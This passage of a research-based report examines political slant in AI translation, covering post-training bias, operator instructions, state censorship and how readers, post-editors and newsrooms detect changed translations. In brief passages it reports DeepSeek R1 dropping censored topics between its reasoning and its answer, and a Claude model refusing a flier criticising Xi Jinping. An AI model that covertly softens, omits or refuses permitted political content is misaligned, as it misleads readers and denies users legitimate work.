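Post-training moved Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from close to neutral on China, at −0.15, to +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. In six of the seven families, post-training shifted the model in the direction expected from the developer's home, towards China for three Chinese developers and away from it for the three Western ones. The exception was Yi, a Chinese model that moved slightly away from China.

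Much of this result depends on Qwen, the only model to end up clearly in favour of China. A split of at least six to one would happen by chance about one time in eight. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that models without post-training might have preferences that a multiple-choice question doesn't reveal. They also can't tell which part of post-training matters, or whether any developer intended the shift.

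In a further experiment with Qwen and the French model Mistral, the researchers varied the language of a story and the language of the question about it separately. Mistral's bias against China was strong when both were in English (−3.02) and almost disappeared when only the story was in Chinese (−0.03). It shrank less when only the question was in Chinese (−1.09). Mistral's English figures are not very reliable, because the model put only 9 per cent of its probability on the two permitted answers. For Qwen, the language of the story and the language of the question both mattered. The text and the instruction in a translation request can also be in different languages, so an auditor should vary each separately.

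### Whether the two studies disagree

The studies measure different things, so both can be right. Lerner and Yvon measured how well a model predicts and translates the sentences of European parties. Bladon and Bent measured which country a model favours when it has to pick one. How well a model predicts and translates a group's language need not match how much it favours that group.

Both effects could occur together in translation. Pretraining would affect how accurately a model translates an unfamiliar way of speaking, while post-training would affect whether it refuses, adds a warning or uses a milder label. Further training on translation examples removed most of the refusals described earlier, which fits this division.

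Lerner and Yvon found that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama rank European parties in nearly the same order by translation quality. If each developer's post-training determined which parties a model translates well, American and Chinese models would probably differ more. But neither company has an obvious reason to train a model to prefer one group in the European Parliament, and developers are much more likely to differ in their attitudes to China.

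A direct test would have the same model translate the same political texts before and after post-training. Models without post-training don't reliably follow instructions, but they can translate if the prompt contains a few example translations. An auditor could then count the softened, omitted and renamed passages for each political side. If these changes appeared only after post-training, post-training would be the cause.

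### Slant by instruction

Slant can also be deliberate. The company that runs a translation service usually gives the model standing instructions that users never see. The company could instruct the model to use a government's official names for military operations, or to leave out criticism of an advertiser. The translation would still be fluent, and users would see no sign of the instruction in it.

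In the rewriting experiment described earlier, models told to adopt an ideological viewpoint shifted posts in the expected directions. An operator who controls the model itself doesn't need an instruction. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven models and 14 languages, and shows that changing the output of certain attention heads while a model runs can shift the politics of its answers in several languages without retraining. The experiment tested opinions, not translation, but an operator could try the same method on a model that translates.

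Instructions work less well for removing a bias. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China fell from 3.09 to 1.37 when asked which country had acted more justifiably, and from 3.11 to 1.99 when asked which had acted less justifiably. A translation service that tells its model to be neutral still has to test the output.

Operators also have legitimate reasons to steer a translation. A newspaper may require certain names for disputed territories, and a court may want every insult kept. Such rules are a problem mainly when readers don't know about them. Baker takes a similar view of human translators who intervene without telling their clients.

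To find out what an instruction does, an auditor can keep the article fixed and change only the prompt. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a design for news translated between Spanish and Chinese, with four prompts, each written in Chinese, Spanish and English. One is a bare request, one gives the model the role of an expert in news translation, one includes where the source text appeared, and one combines role and context. An auditor looking for slant could add a fifth prompt that names a political sponsor.

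### Slant by law

States can require slant from every provider. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models answer questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, explains that Chinese law obliges providers to restrict political content. They do this both when training the model and by filtering what passes through the online service. Anyone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it independently avoids the service's filters, but the model keeps its trained behaviour. The study cites research in which DeepSeek's R1 model showed censorship-like behaviour in several languages and passed it on to smaller models trained on its output.

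For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked R1 in Chinese, in early 2025, to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had censored. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare its reasoning with its answers.

Only 12 requests, or 1.9 per cent, produced an error message or an empty reply. In another 72 cases, about 11 per cent, the reasoning contained key words from the topic but the answer contained none. Neither happened with 20 uncensored topics, most of them about events outside China. The researchers also fed R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared its answers with R1's. R1's answers often lacked words such as "transparency", "facts" and "government".

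This method may overcount suppression, because an answer can address the topic in other words and a second model may have a different writing style. More importantly, the study tested comments rather than translations. A model can change the subject in a comment, but in a translation this would be an obvious error to anyone with the source text. The result still suggests an extra check for models that show their reasoning. If the reasoning discusses a sentence that the translation leaves out, the model evidently processed that sentence.

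Other tests of Chinese models have the same limit:

- Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, asked 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news. Bias was most frequent in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, lower in the Traditional Chinese used in Taiwan, and nearly absent in English.
- The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), only 17 to 41 per cent of their answers were balanced.

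If the language pattern carries over, translations into Chinese need more checking than translations into English. Huang and colleagues also found that R1 sometimes used Simplified characters and mainland terms to answer questions written in Traditional Chinese. An auditor could look for the same change in translations for readers in Taiwan.

Choosing a non-Chinese model may not fully avoid the problem. Hindustan Times' *Chinese censorship is leaking into answers from American AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes answer sensitive questions the way China's censored chatbots do. In one test, a model from Anthropic, citing safety concerns, refused to make a flier criticising Xi Jinping. The report describes this behaviour as unintentional, so deliberate censorship in one country can cause unintended bias in models built elsewhere.

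### Direct tests of translation in China

The clearest evidence of state-mandated slant in translation comes from online services. In 2024, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested five services available in China: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft's Bing. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, the researchers found 11,634 different censorship rules. All five services dropped content automatically, and only Alibaba's notified users. OTTIAQ, the professional order of translators in Quebec, points out that if users believe such a translation is accurate, it may permanently change how they understand a word or concept.

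According to Lantern's summary of the findings, Alibaba and Bing applied their rules only to the text the user entered. Baidu and Tencent applied the same rules to both that text and the translation, and Youdao used a separate set for each. Most of the rules were for Chinese words, so Alibaba and Bing would be more likely to omit a passage from a Chinese text than from the same text entered in English.

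This is direct evidence of deliberate omission, and the omissions favour one side because the rules follow what a state wants hidden. But it concerns filters around a translation system, and doesn't show how a Chinese language model translates without them. The number of rules is also a poor guide to how much text an ordinary user loses, since many of the forbidden phrases may be rare.

The European Parliament study directly tested how well Chinese language models translate, but it used European debates. There seems to be no published test comparing how DeepSeek, Qwen or Kimi translate speeches about Taiwan, Xinjiang or the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre with how they translate similar speeches about other countries.

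An auditor could easily test whether a slant comes from a filter or from the model itself. The auditor would write pairs of sentences that differ only in a name, such as "The police shot students in Beijing" and "The police shot students in Bangkok", and translate them in both directions, using both the developer's online service and a downloaded copy of the model. If a sentence disappears only in the online service, a filter probably removed it. If the downloaded copy also softens the sentence about Beijing but not the one about Bangkok, the model learned the difference in training.

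## Who would notice a changed translation

Most people who read a translation aren't testing it. If a model softens a sentence about Beijing, they don't see how it would translate the same sentence about Bangkok. Whether anyone notices the change depends on who reads the translation, what they can compare it with, and whether they have a reason to check.

### Readers who don't know the source language

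Someone who can't read the original can judge only the translation. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how such readers cope, using 452 visitors to Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors had to retrace the steps of a fictional Spanish speaker who had lost something in the museum. For each of four short Spanish messages with English translations, they said whether the translation seemed correct and chose which of two pictures showed the place in the message.

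The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors. Some visitors got errors that read oddly but still led to the right picture, such as "a bristle instrument" for a string instrument. Others got more fluent translations whose changed meaning was either harmless or pointed to the wrong picture. In one misleading case, the Spanish speaker had stepped on letters from many languages, but the English version had "write" instead.

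| Visitors' Spanish | Visitors | Errors they noticed | Chose the wrong picture more often after a misleading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | None | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Only those that read oddly | Yes |
| High | 36 | All kinds | No |

"None" in the third column means these visitors did not rate the faulty translations clearly lower than the correct ones. With only about 20 people for each kind of error, the study could have missed a small difference. Still, the visitors didn't mark down even the odd English, which native English speakers had recognised as odd in an earlier check.

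The kind of error also did not significantly affect visitors' confidence in their choice of picture. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who did not know Spanish relied on the translations mainly because they could not assess them, rather than because they were sure the translations were right.

These visitors saw the Spanish text and learned after each choice whether they had been right. Readers of foreign news usually have neither advantage, but an article is longer than a one-line message, and a reader who knows the subject may spot a claim that doesn't fit.

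### Why a softened sentence is harder to catch than a garbled one

One of the invented translations from earlier, "The government has made gun down the protesters", is bad English, so any English speaker can see that something went wrong. Another, "The government used force against the protesters", is grammatical and describes something that governments do, so nothing in it signals a fault. If models do favour typical phrasing, this softened version may even look more natural than a faithful one.

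The surrounding text can sometimes reveal the change. If the next sentence mentions two dead children, "used force" sounds too weak. But readers lose that clue if the model also softens or omits the next sentence.

Users seem to lose more trust in a translation system over errors they can see. A pilot survey in *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) found that clumsy output damaged users' trust much more than fluent output with the wrong meaning. The museum visitors showed a weaker form of this pattern. They rated their willingness to use the system again, on a scale from 1 to 5, at an average of 2.81 after odd but harmless errors, 2.90 after misleading ones and 3.00 after fluent errors that didn't affect their choice.

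These differences are small, and the visitors who saw misleading errors might have trusted the system more if they had not known that they had picked the wrong picture. People can therefore come to trust a system more as it becomes more fluent, even if its translations are no more faithful.

### Bilingual readers

The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed every kind of error, but they had both texts in front of them and were told to judge the translation. Most bilingual readers have no reason to read a news story twice, so they read only the version that reaches them first.

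Some platforms now translate posts without the reader asking. X, formerly Twitter, does this, according to Adeyinka (2026), in *Did Elon Musk Unite or Divide The World With Translated Twitter Posts*. A bilingual reader can discover a change only by opening the original, and a fluent English translation gives them little reason to do so.

Knowing some of a language gives readers little protection against a misleading translation. The visitors who knew some Spanish were by far the largest group, and the misleading errors fooled them too. Noticing that a translation has softened a word probably takes even better knowledge, because the reader has to sense how strong the original word is. Someone with school German may know that *niederschießen* involves shooting without knowing how brutal it sounds.

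### Professional correctors

Translation companies and some newsrooms pay people to correct machine translations, a job called post-editing. Post-editors know both languages and are supposed to compare the texts, but they still miss serious errors.

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, had 24 professional translators correct translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. The translation system NLLB had produced the translations, and the researchers had added 13 serious errors to them. Six translators worked without help. Three other groups of six saw possible errors highlighted, with a different highlighting method for each group.

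| Planted error | Corrected without highlights | Corrected with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted negation | 50% | 33–50% |
| Verb turned into its opposite | 67% | 67–83% |
| Swapped numbers | 17% | 33–67% |
| Added text | 100% | 50–100% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 60–63% |

The deleted negation turned "No significant differences were found" into a statement that there were significant differences. At least half the translators in every group left the error in, although two of the three methods had highlighted it in both languages. Each percentage for a single error is based on six people, so 50 per cent means three. But the overall result, that professionals working without highlights missed more than half of the planted errors, is hard to attribute to one careless person.

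Most of the translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the correction rates suggest that the highlights did help. People who correct translations may therefore be poor judges of how much they overlook.

All these errors were plain mistakes of fact or meaning. A corrector can more easily accept the machine's wording when it softens an accusation, because "used force" isn't exactly false. The study of Atwood's novel also suggests this, since professional correctors restored only a few of the lost emotional peaks.

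Knowing the subject may help as much as knowing the languages. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, compared two groups who corrected French machine translations of English research abstracts. One group had four members, a mix of translators, linguists and translation students. The other had 16 researchers in language technology, the field of the abstracts, who were encouraged to work on their own publications.

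In the 24 translations that both groups corrected, the translators left 37 per cent of the machine errors untouched (131 of 358), while the researchers left 19 per cent (68 of 353). But the translators' group had only four members, and many of the errors concerned technical terms, which favours specialists. Minder and colleagues also suggest that the translators may have left more errors because translators learn to change only what they must.

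The researchers' versions used the right terms more often, but a larger share of their remaining errors changed the meaning. For a political speech, this suggests pairing a translator with someone who knows the dispute and its vocabulary.

### Speakers who check their own words

A speaker knows what they meant to say and how strongly, but often can't read the translation. A common remedy is back-translation, which means translating the output back into the source language and comparing the result with the original.

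The best-known test of who would notice a changed translation comes from medicine. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 65 physicians who knew no Chinese 28 sentences from take-home instructions for hospital patients in San Francisco, each with a Chinese version by Google Translate. The physicians decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence. Three bilingual physicians had already judged which translations were accurate and how much harm the others could do.

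Every physician first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw a back-translation of each sentence, and 30 saw an automatic quality score expressed in words such as "retains most of the meaning". The researchers measured performance by adding a physician's confidence for each correct decision and subtracting it for each wrong one, so a physician who was always right and always fully confident would score 100.

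With the quality score, the average rose from 11.2 to 19.6. With back-translation, it hardly moved, from 7.9 to 8.6. But for the most dangerous translations, back-translation was the better help:

| What the English sentence was about | Risk to the patient | Correct decisions with back-translation | Correct decisions with quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and drugs for epilepsy | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
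| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |

The score explains much of this. Of nine translations that could cause moderate or worse harm, two were rated as consistent with the source, five as retaining most of the meaning, and two got the lowest rating. An error in one word can endanger a patient while leaving most of the sentence intact, just as a missing "not" can reverse a statement in a speech.

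Back-translation did worse overall because the physicians who used it were worse at recognising accurate translations. The second translation can introduce a strange phrase even when the Chinese text is fine. Back-translation did catch the worst errors, but physicians rated their confidence in using it at work at only 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the quality score.

A press office could accept those false alarms more easily than a busy hospital. Having a colleague check an accurate translation takes some time, while publishing a reversed statement can cause a diplomatic dispute. Back-translation should therefore be useful for finding reversals, missing agents and wrong names in a speaker's own text.

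Back-translation is less reliable for contested terms and tone. Suppose a model translates the Hebrew *mehabel* ("terrorist") as "militant". Translating "militant" into Hebrew may well produce *mehabel* again, because the word is so common in Israeli news. The Israeli speaker would see a perfect match and not learn that the English is milder. None of the medical sentences tested this kind of change.

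A newer experiment compared back-translation with other aids. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether translations of COVID-19 guidance were good enough to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were, so guessing would give 50 per cent correct decisions. Each participant decided first without help and then with one of four aids:

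| Aid | Correct decisions | Correct decisions changed to wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights on suspected errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |

For the table of questions and answers, a language model wrote questions about the English text and answered each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. For the invented German sentence, the question "What did the government do to the protesters?" would get the answers "had them gunned down" and "used force against them". The difference reveals the softened verb, provided that one of the questions covers it and the back-translation doesn't restore the original word.

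The highlights were the only aid that brought no significant improvement, perhaps because they marked words in a language the participants couldn't read. Explanations by a language model led people to abandon more correct decisions than any other aid did. Even with the best aid, people were wrong nearly a quarter of the time. With most aids, they were better at confirming good translations than at spotting bad ones.

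These aids help the person who sends a text more than the person who receives it. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation wouldn't suit someone who reads only the target language. If someone who reads only English back-translates the English version of a Russian speech, they get a Russian text they can't read.

### Warnings to readers

A translation service could tell readers which passages to distrust. Li, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) tested this in *An Investigation of Warning Erroneous Chat Translations in Cross-lingual Communication*, using a simulated chat with a foreign partner. Participants read messages presented as translations into their own language and chose the most sensible of three replies. They went through the chat twice, once with a warning next to each faulty translation and once without. The researchers collected 604 responses in English, 635 in Chinese and 621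 in Japanese.

The faulty messages were very bad because the researchers had put them through a poor translation system and then through Google Translate twenty times. Even so, only about 77 per cent of the English speakers, 74 per cent of the Chinese speakers and 54 per cent of the Japanese speakers said they had noticed errors without the warnings.

Some of the others had found innocent explanations for the errors. Japanese speakers often leave out the subject or object of a sentence, so Japanese participants took some errors for ordinary omissions. English and Chinese participants took some for jokes or slang. If people can explain away garbled text, they have even less reason to question a mild but fluent sentence.

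About 70 per cent of participants rated the warnings as helpful, and about 75 per cent made different choices in the two rounds. The second figure is weak evidence that the warnings had an effect, because people may choose differently when they go through the same chat again. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether the warnings helped people understand what their partner meant.

The warnings were also always right, because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. A real service would need a program that detects changed meaning, and automatic quality scores often miss changes of tone. A general notice that "this translation may contain errors" needs no such program, but it doesn't identify which sentence to doubt.

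Warnings could introduce their own slant. If a service warned readers whenever a translation scored low, the warnings might appear more often on speeches by the radical left, which scored lowest in the European Parliament study. Readers might then distrust the speakers as well as the translations.

### Do public texts correct themselves?

Many bilingual people read important political texts, so one might expect somebody to object to any serious change. A simple calculation shows when this is likely. If *n* bilingual readers see both versions, and each has a probability *p* of noticing the change and objecting in public, the chance of at least one objection is:

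1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With invented numbers:

| Text | Change | Readers of both versions | Chance that each one objects | Chance of any objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Gross error | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| Leader's speech | Softening | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about 10% |
| Local news item | Gross error | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | about 5% |
| Local news item | Softening | 50 | 1 in 100,000 | about 0.05% |

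The formula assumes that readers notice errors independently, though in practice one complaint prompts others to look. It still shows that a large audience is likely to catch blatant errors but much less likely to catch subtle ones.

A case from January 2026 fits the first row. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, posted a message on X in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, thanking the country's president for his good wishes on India's Republic Day. IANS (2026) reported that the translation by Grok, the platform's AI assistant, accused the Maldivian government of involvement in "anti-India campaigns". According to NDTV's *Grok Fuels Trouble For India-Maldives?*, users found the error when they noticed how little the translation resembled his post. NewsX (2026) reports that they noticed quickly and that Grok's team then updated the translation.

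This case supports the argument that the public will notice a changed translation, even from a language with few speakers. But the change was easy to notice because the author was a head of government, the original was public, and the translation was absurd for a thank-you note. If Grok had only made Modi's thanks less warm, users would probably not have complained. Cases like this also can't show how often public scrutiny catches errors, because unnoticed errors never reach the news.

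Readers may be least likely to object when a change matches their own usage. In February 2025, the Japanese broadcaster NHK ended an automatic subtitling service after its Chinese subtitles called the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, by their Chinese name, Diaoyu. An employee noticed the name, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. "Diaoyu" would have been the normal name for many of the Chinese speakers who relied on the subtitles. Similarly, "the West Bank" would be the normal name for English speakers reading a translation of an Israeli politician who had said "Judea and Samaria".

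Public correction can create slant even when the system itself has no leaning. Suppose a system makes 100 changes, of which 50 harm each side. The first side has many bilingual supporters, who correct 40 of the changes that harm it. The second side has few, who correct only ten. That leaves ten changes that harm the first side and 40 that harm the second.

Many translations are never checked publicly. Someone who pastes a foreign speech into a chatbot gets a version that nobody else sees, even if millions of people know the original. A correction to a published translation doesn't reach that reader. A local report about a village council may have no bilingual readers interested in checking it.

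Private statements have the least protection against a changed translation. The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026) mentions a man who was arrested after a machine translated his greeting as a threat. A leader's staff can publish a correction within hours, but a private person may not learn of the change until someone acts on it. Asylum applicants who can't read their own record may not learn of it even then.

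## Translating for news reports

Journalists use machine translation to follow foreign media, quote people who speak other languages and publish whole articles for readers abroad. Few readers can compare a translation with its source, but a news organisation can have someone who knows both languages do so before publication. How thoroughly it checks depends on what the translation is for. Publishers have described their checks on whole articles in some detail but have said much less publicly about quotations, although a mistranslated quotation attributes to a named person something they did not say.

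### Following foreign media

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, runs a tool that translates its members' online news into English as it appears. When Kurczabinska and Noir (2021) presented it, the tool took in 1,500 articles a day and had about 400 users at 45 member channels. By March 2025, the network through which broadcasters share these stories was collecting nearly 3,000 a day, according to the EBU's *YEP News* (2025). The BBC has worked on a similar tool for its language services. BBC News Labs' *Live Page Translation* gives the example of a Hausa service journalist who might be following news in Arabic, Turkish, Somali and Swahili.

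Nobody publishes these translations, so a clumsy phrase does little harm, but a softened headline can lead an editor to skip a story. Suppose an editor can open 50 of 1,500 translated articles a day and picks the ones with the most serious headlines. The editor would probably open "Government had protesters gunned down, opposition says" but might skip the same story under "Opposition criticises government's use of force". Readers won't complain about the missing report because they won't know about it. A model's refusal to translate, which the GDELT Project encountered with world news, can hide a story in the same way.

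A newsroom can estimate how many articles it wrongly skips by having speakers of the source languages read a random sample of the skipped ones. If they find three in 100 that the editor should have opened, the newsroom is missing about 40 a day, though this estimate is rough because three is a small count. The editor may have misjudged some of these articles even though the headline was translated well, so the checkers need to record whether the English headline was at fault.

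### Publishing whole articles

Le Monde in English, the French newspaper's edition for readers abroad, has described its translation process more fully than most outlets. In The Connexion's *How Le Monde in English finally broke even with AI and subscriptions*, its editor-in-chief, Elvire Camus, explains that a version of ChatGPT designed for Le Monde's articles writes the first translation, professional translators correct it, and bilingual editors proofread the result. With a team of ten, the edition has translated about half of the articles Le Monde produces.

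Le Monde added the second human check after it soon found that one round of editing wasn't enough, as it had expected it to be, Arnaud Aubron, who leads the project, told Twipe, a company that makes software for publishers. In 2022, an editor told The Linguist that outside agencies usually corrected the machine's drafts, but that the in-house team occasionally worked straight from a draft when it needed a story within an hour or two. Breaking news is also where new accusations are most likely to appear. The edition has since stopped using an agency and has 15,000 subscribers, according to Carzon in *Profitable by 2026*.

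Camus also doesn't want to turn Le Monde into an American newspaper, and thinks copying the style of The New York Times or the BBC would be a mistake. If models do favour typical phrasing, an editor with this aim has a reason to undo some of it.

Her account also has a good example of the selection Baker describes. Le Monde published about 20 articles on a disputed report about French public broadcasting, and editors at the English edition chose to translate an editorial because it explained a complicated story well. Readers abroad therefore got the newspaper's opinion of the affair.

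Other French newspapers have followed. Les Echos uses both ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude and has English-speaking journalists proofread the translations, while Le Figaro has given the work to an outside company, Worldcrunch. Using two models is safer only if both work from the French, because a second model that only polishes the first one's English will keep any verb the first one softened.

Four native Polish speakers run BBC News Polska, a pilot website that translates and adapts the BBC's English reports. They use a tool from the EBU that translates with DeepL. The BBC's Fiona Crack told Tobitt, in *Inside the pilot BBC World Service website using AI translation*, that journalists see and approve everything before publication and that each translated article discloses the use of AI in a line at the bottom. The BBC announced similar services in Hungarian and Romanian for June 2026, also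 with human oversight and labels, according to AIB's *BBC World Service to launch Hungarian and Romanian services* (2026).

The Polish team may also add local data or comments from a Polish expert to a report. This is ordinary journalism, but it makes changes harder to trace. Someone comparing the two versions can't always tell whether an editor chose a different label for Polish readers or the machine translation produced it and nobody changed it.

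News agencies matter even more because other media reprint their work. Ramachandran, the technology chief at Reuters, writes in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists* that more than 100 of the agency's translators use its tool CheckMATE to improve machine translations in seven languages, and edit the output before publication. He adds that when the tool flagged an error, it was the translators who knew whether the fix kept the right register and tone. Reuters separately offers machine translations of US company news in eight languages, according to LSEG's *Reuters News in Local Languages*. A customer who wants to quote a Reuters translation should find out which service produced it.

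Unlike the BBC, the EBU's public website, YEP News, says it publishes automatic translations first, in five languages, and replaces them when a journalist has verified a version. Each article has a button for reporting errors. People who can't read the source mostly miss fluent errors, so the site will probably get more complaints about garbled sentences than about softened ones. But it also directs readers to the original publisher's page, where a bilingual reader can check a suspicious phrase.

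Small newsrooms often have nobody to build such a system. The American Journalism Project's *How AI-assisted translation helps newsrooms reach new audiences* describes how Boyle Heights Beat, in Los Angeles, used prompts written by CPI, a newsroom in Puerto Rico, to translate emergency information into Spanish during the 2025 wildfires. Borrowing a tested prompt makes sense in an emergency, but newsrooms should check the prompt's instructions on names and tone before using it for political news.

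### What the rules require

Most published rules call for human review and disclosure. When the Associated Press (AP) first allowed AI to translate its English stories into Spanish, it required a member of its Spanish-language staff to edit the translations. It also promised to disclose the practice, because a translation can "represent a considerable change to a story", according to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*. A July 2026 revision permits translation and requires a journalist to review all AI output, according to the summary in MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026).

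Requiring review by "a journalist" is weaker than requiring review by "Spanish-language staff". A journalist who speaks only English could meet the first requirement by reading an English translation, finding nothing odd and approving it. Even professional correctors who had both texts missed more than half of the planted errors in the experiment described earlier. A useful rule would require the reviewer to know the source language and to read the source.

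Participating broadcasters in the EBU's network show a standard label, "Translated with the help of Artificial Intelligence", beside translated stories, according to the EBU's *A European Perspective*. Global Voices, an international network of writers and translators, is more suspicious of the technology. Because no program can reliably recognise AI translations, it reserves the right to review any text that shows signs of dependence on AI, ask for a rewrite or reject it (Global Voices, 2025).

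Tone and contested names get much less attention. YEP News' *Aggregator Editorial Framework* (2024) provides for corrections and gives prominence to human-verified translations, but it doesn't cover how to translate an insult or a disputed place name. This gap seems widespread. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI, 2026) reports that researchers who examined 97 newsroom AI policies found them poorly equipped to deal with subtle biases in third-party tools. The policies seldom gave practical guidance on such tools.

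A news organisation's style guide helps, since it usually specifies which names its reporters use. For translation, it also needs a rule that house style applies only to the newsroom's own sentences, while quotations keep the speaker's term. A newspaper that writes "the West Bank" can then still quote an Israeli minister who says "Judea and Samaria". A translation program needs explicit instructions about where house style applies, and an editor can use a fixed list of terms to check whether the translation follows them.

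### How often news translations go wrong

There is little research on how often machine translation changes the political meaning of a news story where a human translator would have preserved it. CNTI's *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism* (2025) reviewed 55 studies and articles. One of them, on international news in Tanzania, found faults in about 13 per cent of the translated sentences. But that count includes minor ambiguities and lost cultural details, such as "street food" translated into Kiswahili as "food of the road", so it measures translation quality rather than slant.

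The same review found that research on bias in machine translation deals mainly with gender, and mostly with translation into English. Its bibliography lists a 2024 study by Alonso Jiménez and Rosado on the framing of election news that ChatGPT generated and translated. That study is close to the subject, but a story written by a model isn't a good substitute for one written by a reporter. *Impact of automatic post-editing and prompting strategies on the linguistic features*, by Scourneau, examines editorials translated from English into French. Editorials are full of judgement and would suit a test of political meaning, but Scourneau studies their linguistic features. The paper also cites a literature review that found GPT translations comparable to human ones on automatic scores, though those scores often miss changes of tone.

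Newsrooms could produce better evidence themselves. A publisher that edits machine-translated drafts could keep both the draft and the published version, then compare a few hundred accusations in the two. This would show how often editors had to restore a verb or a name, and whom the machine's changes had favoured.

For now, documented cases have to serve. They show what can happen, but not how often.

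NHK's subtitles called the Senkaku Islands "Diaoyu" on 10 February 2025, in a live report on China's reaction to a Japan-US summit. NHK's system generated English subtitles from the programme's audio, and Google's AI translated them into Chinese and other languages in real time, according to a Jiji news agency report in the AI Incident Database, *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025). Nobody could review the subtitles before they appeared.

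NHK shut down the service, which had run for five years, on the day its employee noticed the name. It told the public two days later. NHK's president said that unstable translations made the service unsuitable and that the broadcaster urgently needed its own system.

One subtitle read "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture", according to a Yomiuri article in the same database, *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025). The phrase combines China's name for the islands with Japan's claim that they belong to a Japanese prefecture. No government would use that wording, so the system probably chose the usual Chinese word and translated the rest literally. Whatever the cause, NHK had reason to treat the mistake as serious, because it is Japan's public broadcaster and the subtitle changed a name on which the two countries disagree.

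Grok also mistranslated Modi's message to the Maldives, but this looks like very poor translation from a language with few speakers, and much less like a leaning against the Maldives. NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"* prints the two versions. Grok's version turned India's Republic Day into Independence Day and put the Maldivian government "at the forefront" of protests against India. It begins with "Sukuriyya", apparently the Dhivehi word for thanks, and later refers to "this Sukuriya government", so Grok seems to have mistaken the word for a name.

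Users noticed the error within hours, since IANS reported their complaints on the day of the post. It is less clear how long the false version stayed up, because NewsX reported that Grok's team updated it but didn't establish when. Dated screenshots or a statement from X would be evidence, but asking Grok wouldn't settle it, because a chatbot can give a plausible account of its own platform without any record of what happened there. Screenshots of the false version were already circulating, so a correction on X couldn't reach everyone.

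### Handling a quoted accusation

Even if a newsroom doesn't have time to check every sentence of a translated foreign speech, it has time to check the one it plans to quote.

AI software can introduce errors into news reports even when no translation is involved. On 14 April 2026, The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as calling politicians who had changed parties "turncoats". The words came from an AI summary of his views, which the software had presented as a quotation. The newspaper replaced them with real quotations on 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, in a correction that Columbia Journalism Review called humiliating.

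A false quotation would be harder to find in a translated speech. Anyone who doubts an English quotation from an English speech can search the transcript for it. The English words of a translated quotation may not exist anywhere else, even when the translation is perfect, so a search that finds nothing proves nothing. The journalist therefore has to keep the link to the original:

1. Save the original words, in text or audio, with the sentences before and after them. Note the date, the place of publication, the translation system and the instruction.
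2. Translate the passage with two different systems, both working from the original. Ask for a translation, not a summary or a polished version.
3. Compare the verb, the agent and the label. Then look for a missing "not" and for words such as "reportedly".
4. Ask a speaker of the language to check those words against the original, even if the two translations agree.
5. If the wording is disputed, or if the story depends on it, publish the original words beside the English.

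Take the invented German accusation again, "Die Regierung hat die Demonstranten niederschießen lassen." Suppose one system gives "The government gunned down the protesters" and the other "The government used force against the rioters":

| | First system | Second system | What to ask the German speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | gunned down | used force against | Does the verb mean shooting, and how brutal does it sound? |
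| Agent | the government | the government | Did the government shoot, or did it have others do so? |
| Label | protesters | rioters | Would the protesters' supporters use this word? |

The journalist can use the differences in verb and label to decide what to check. The systems' agreement about who did the shooting is misleading, because both dropped *lassen*, which shows that others did it. A journalist who checked only the differences would miss this error.

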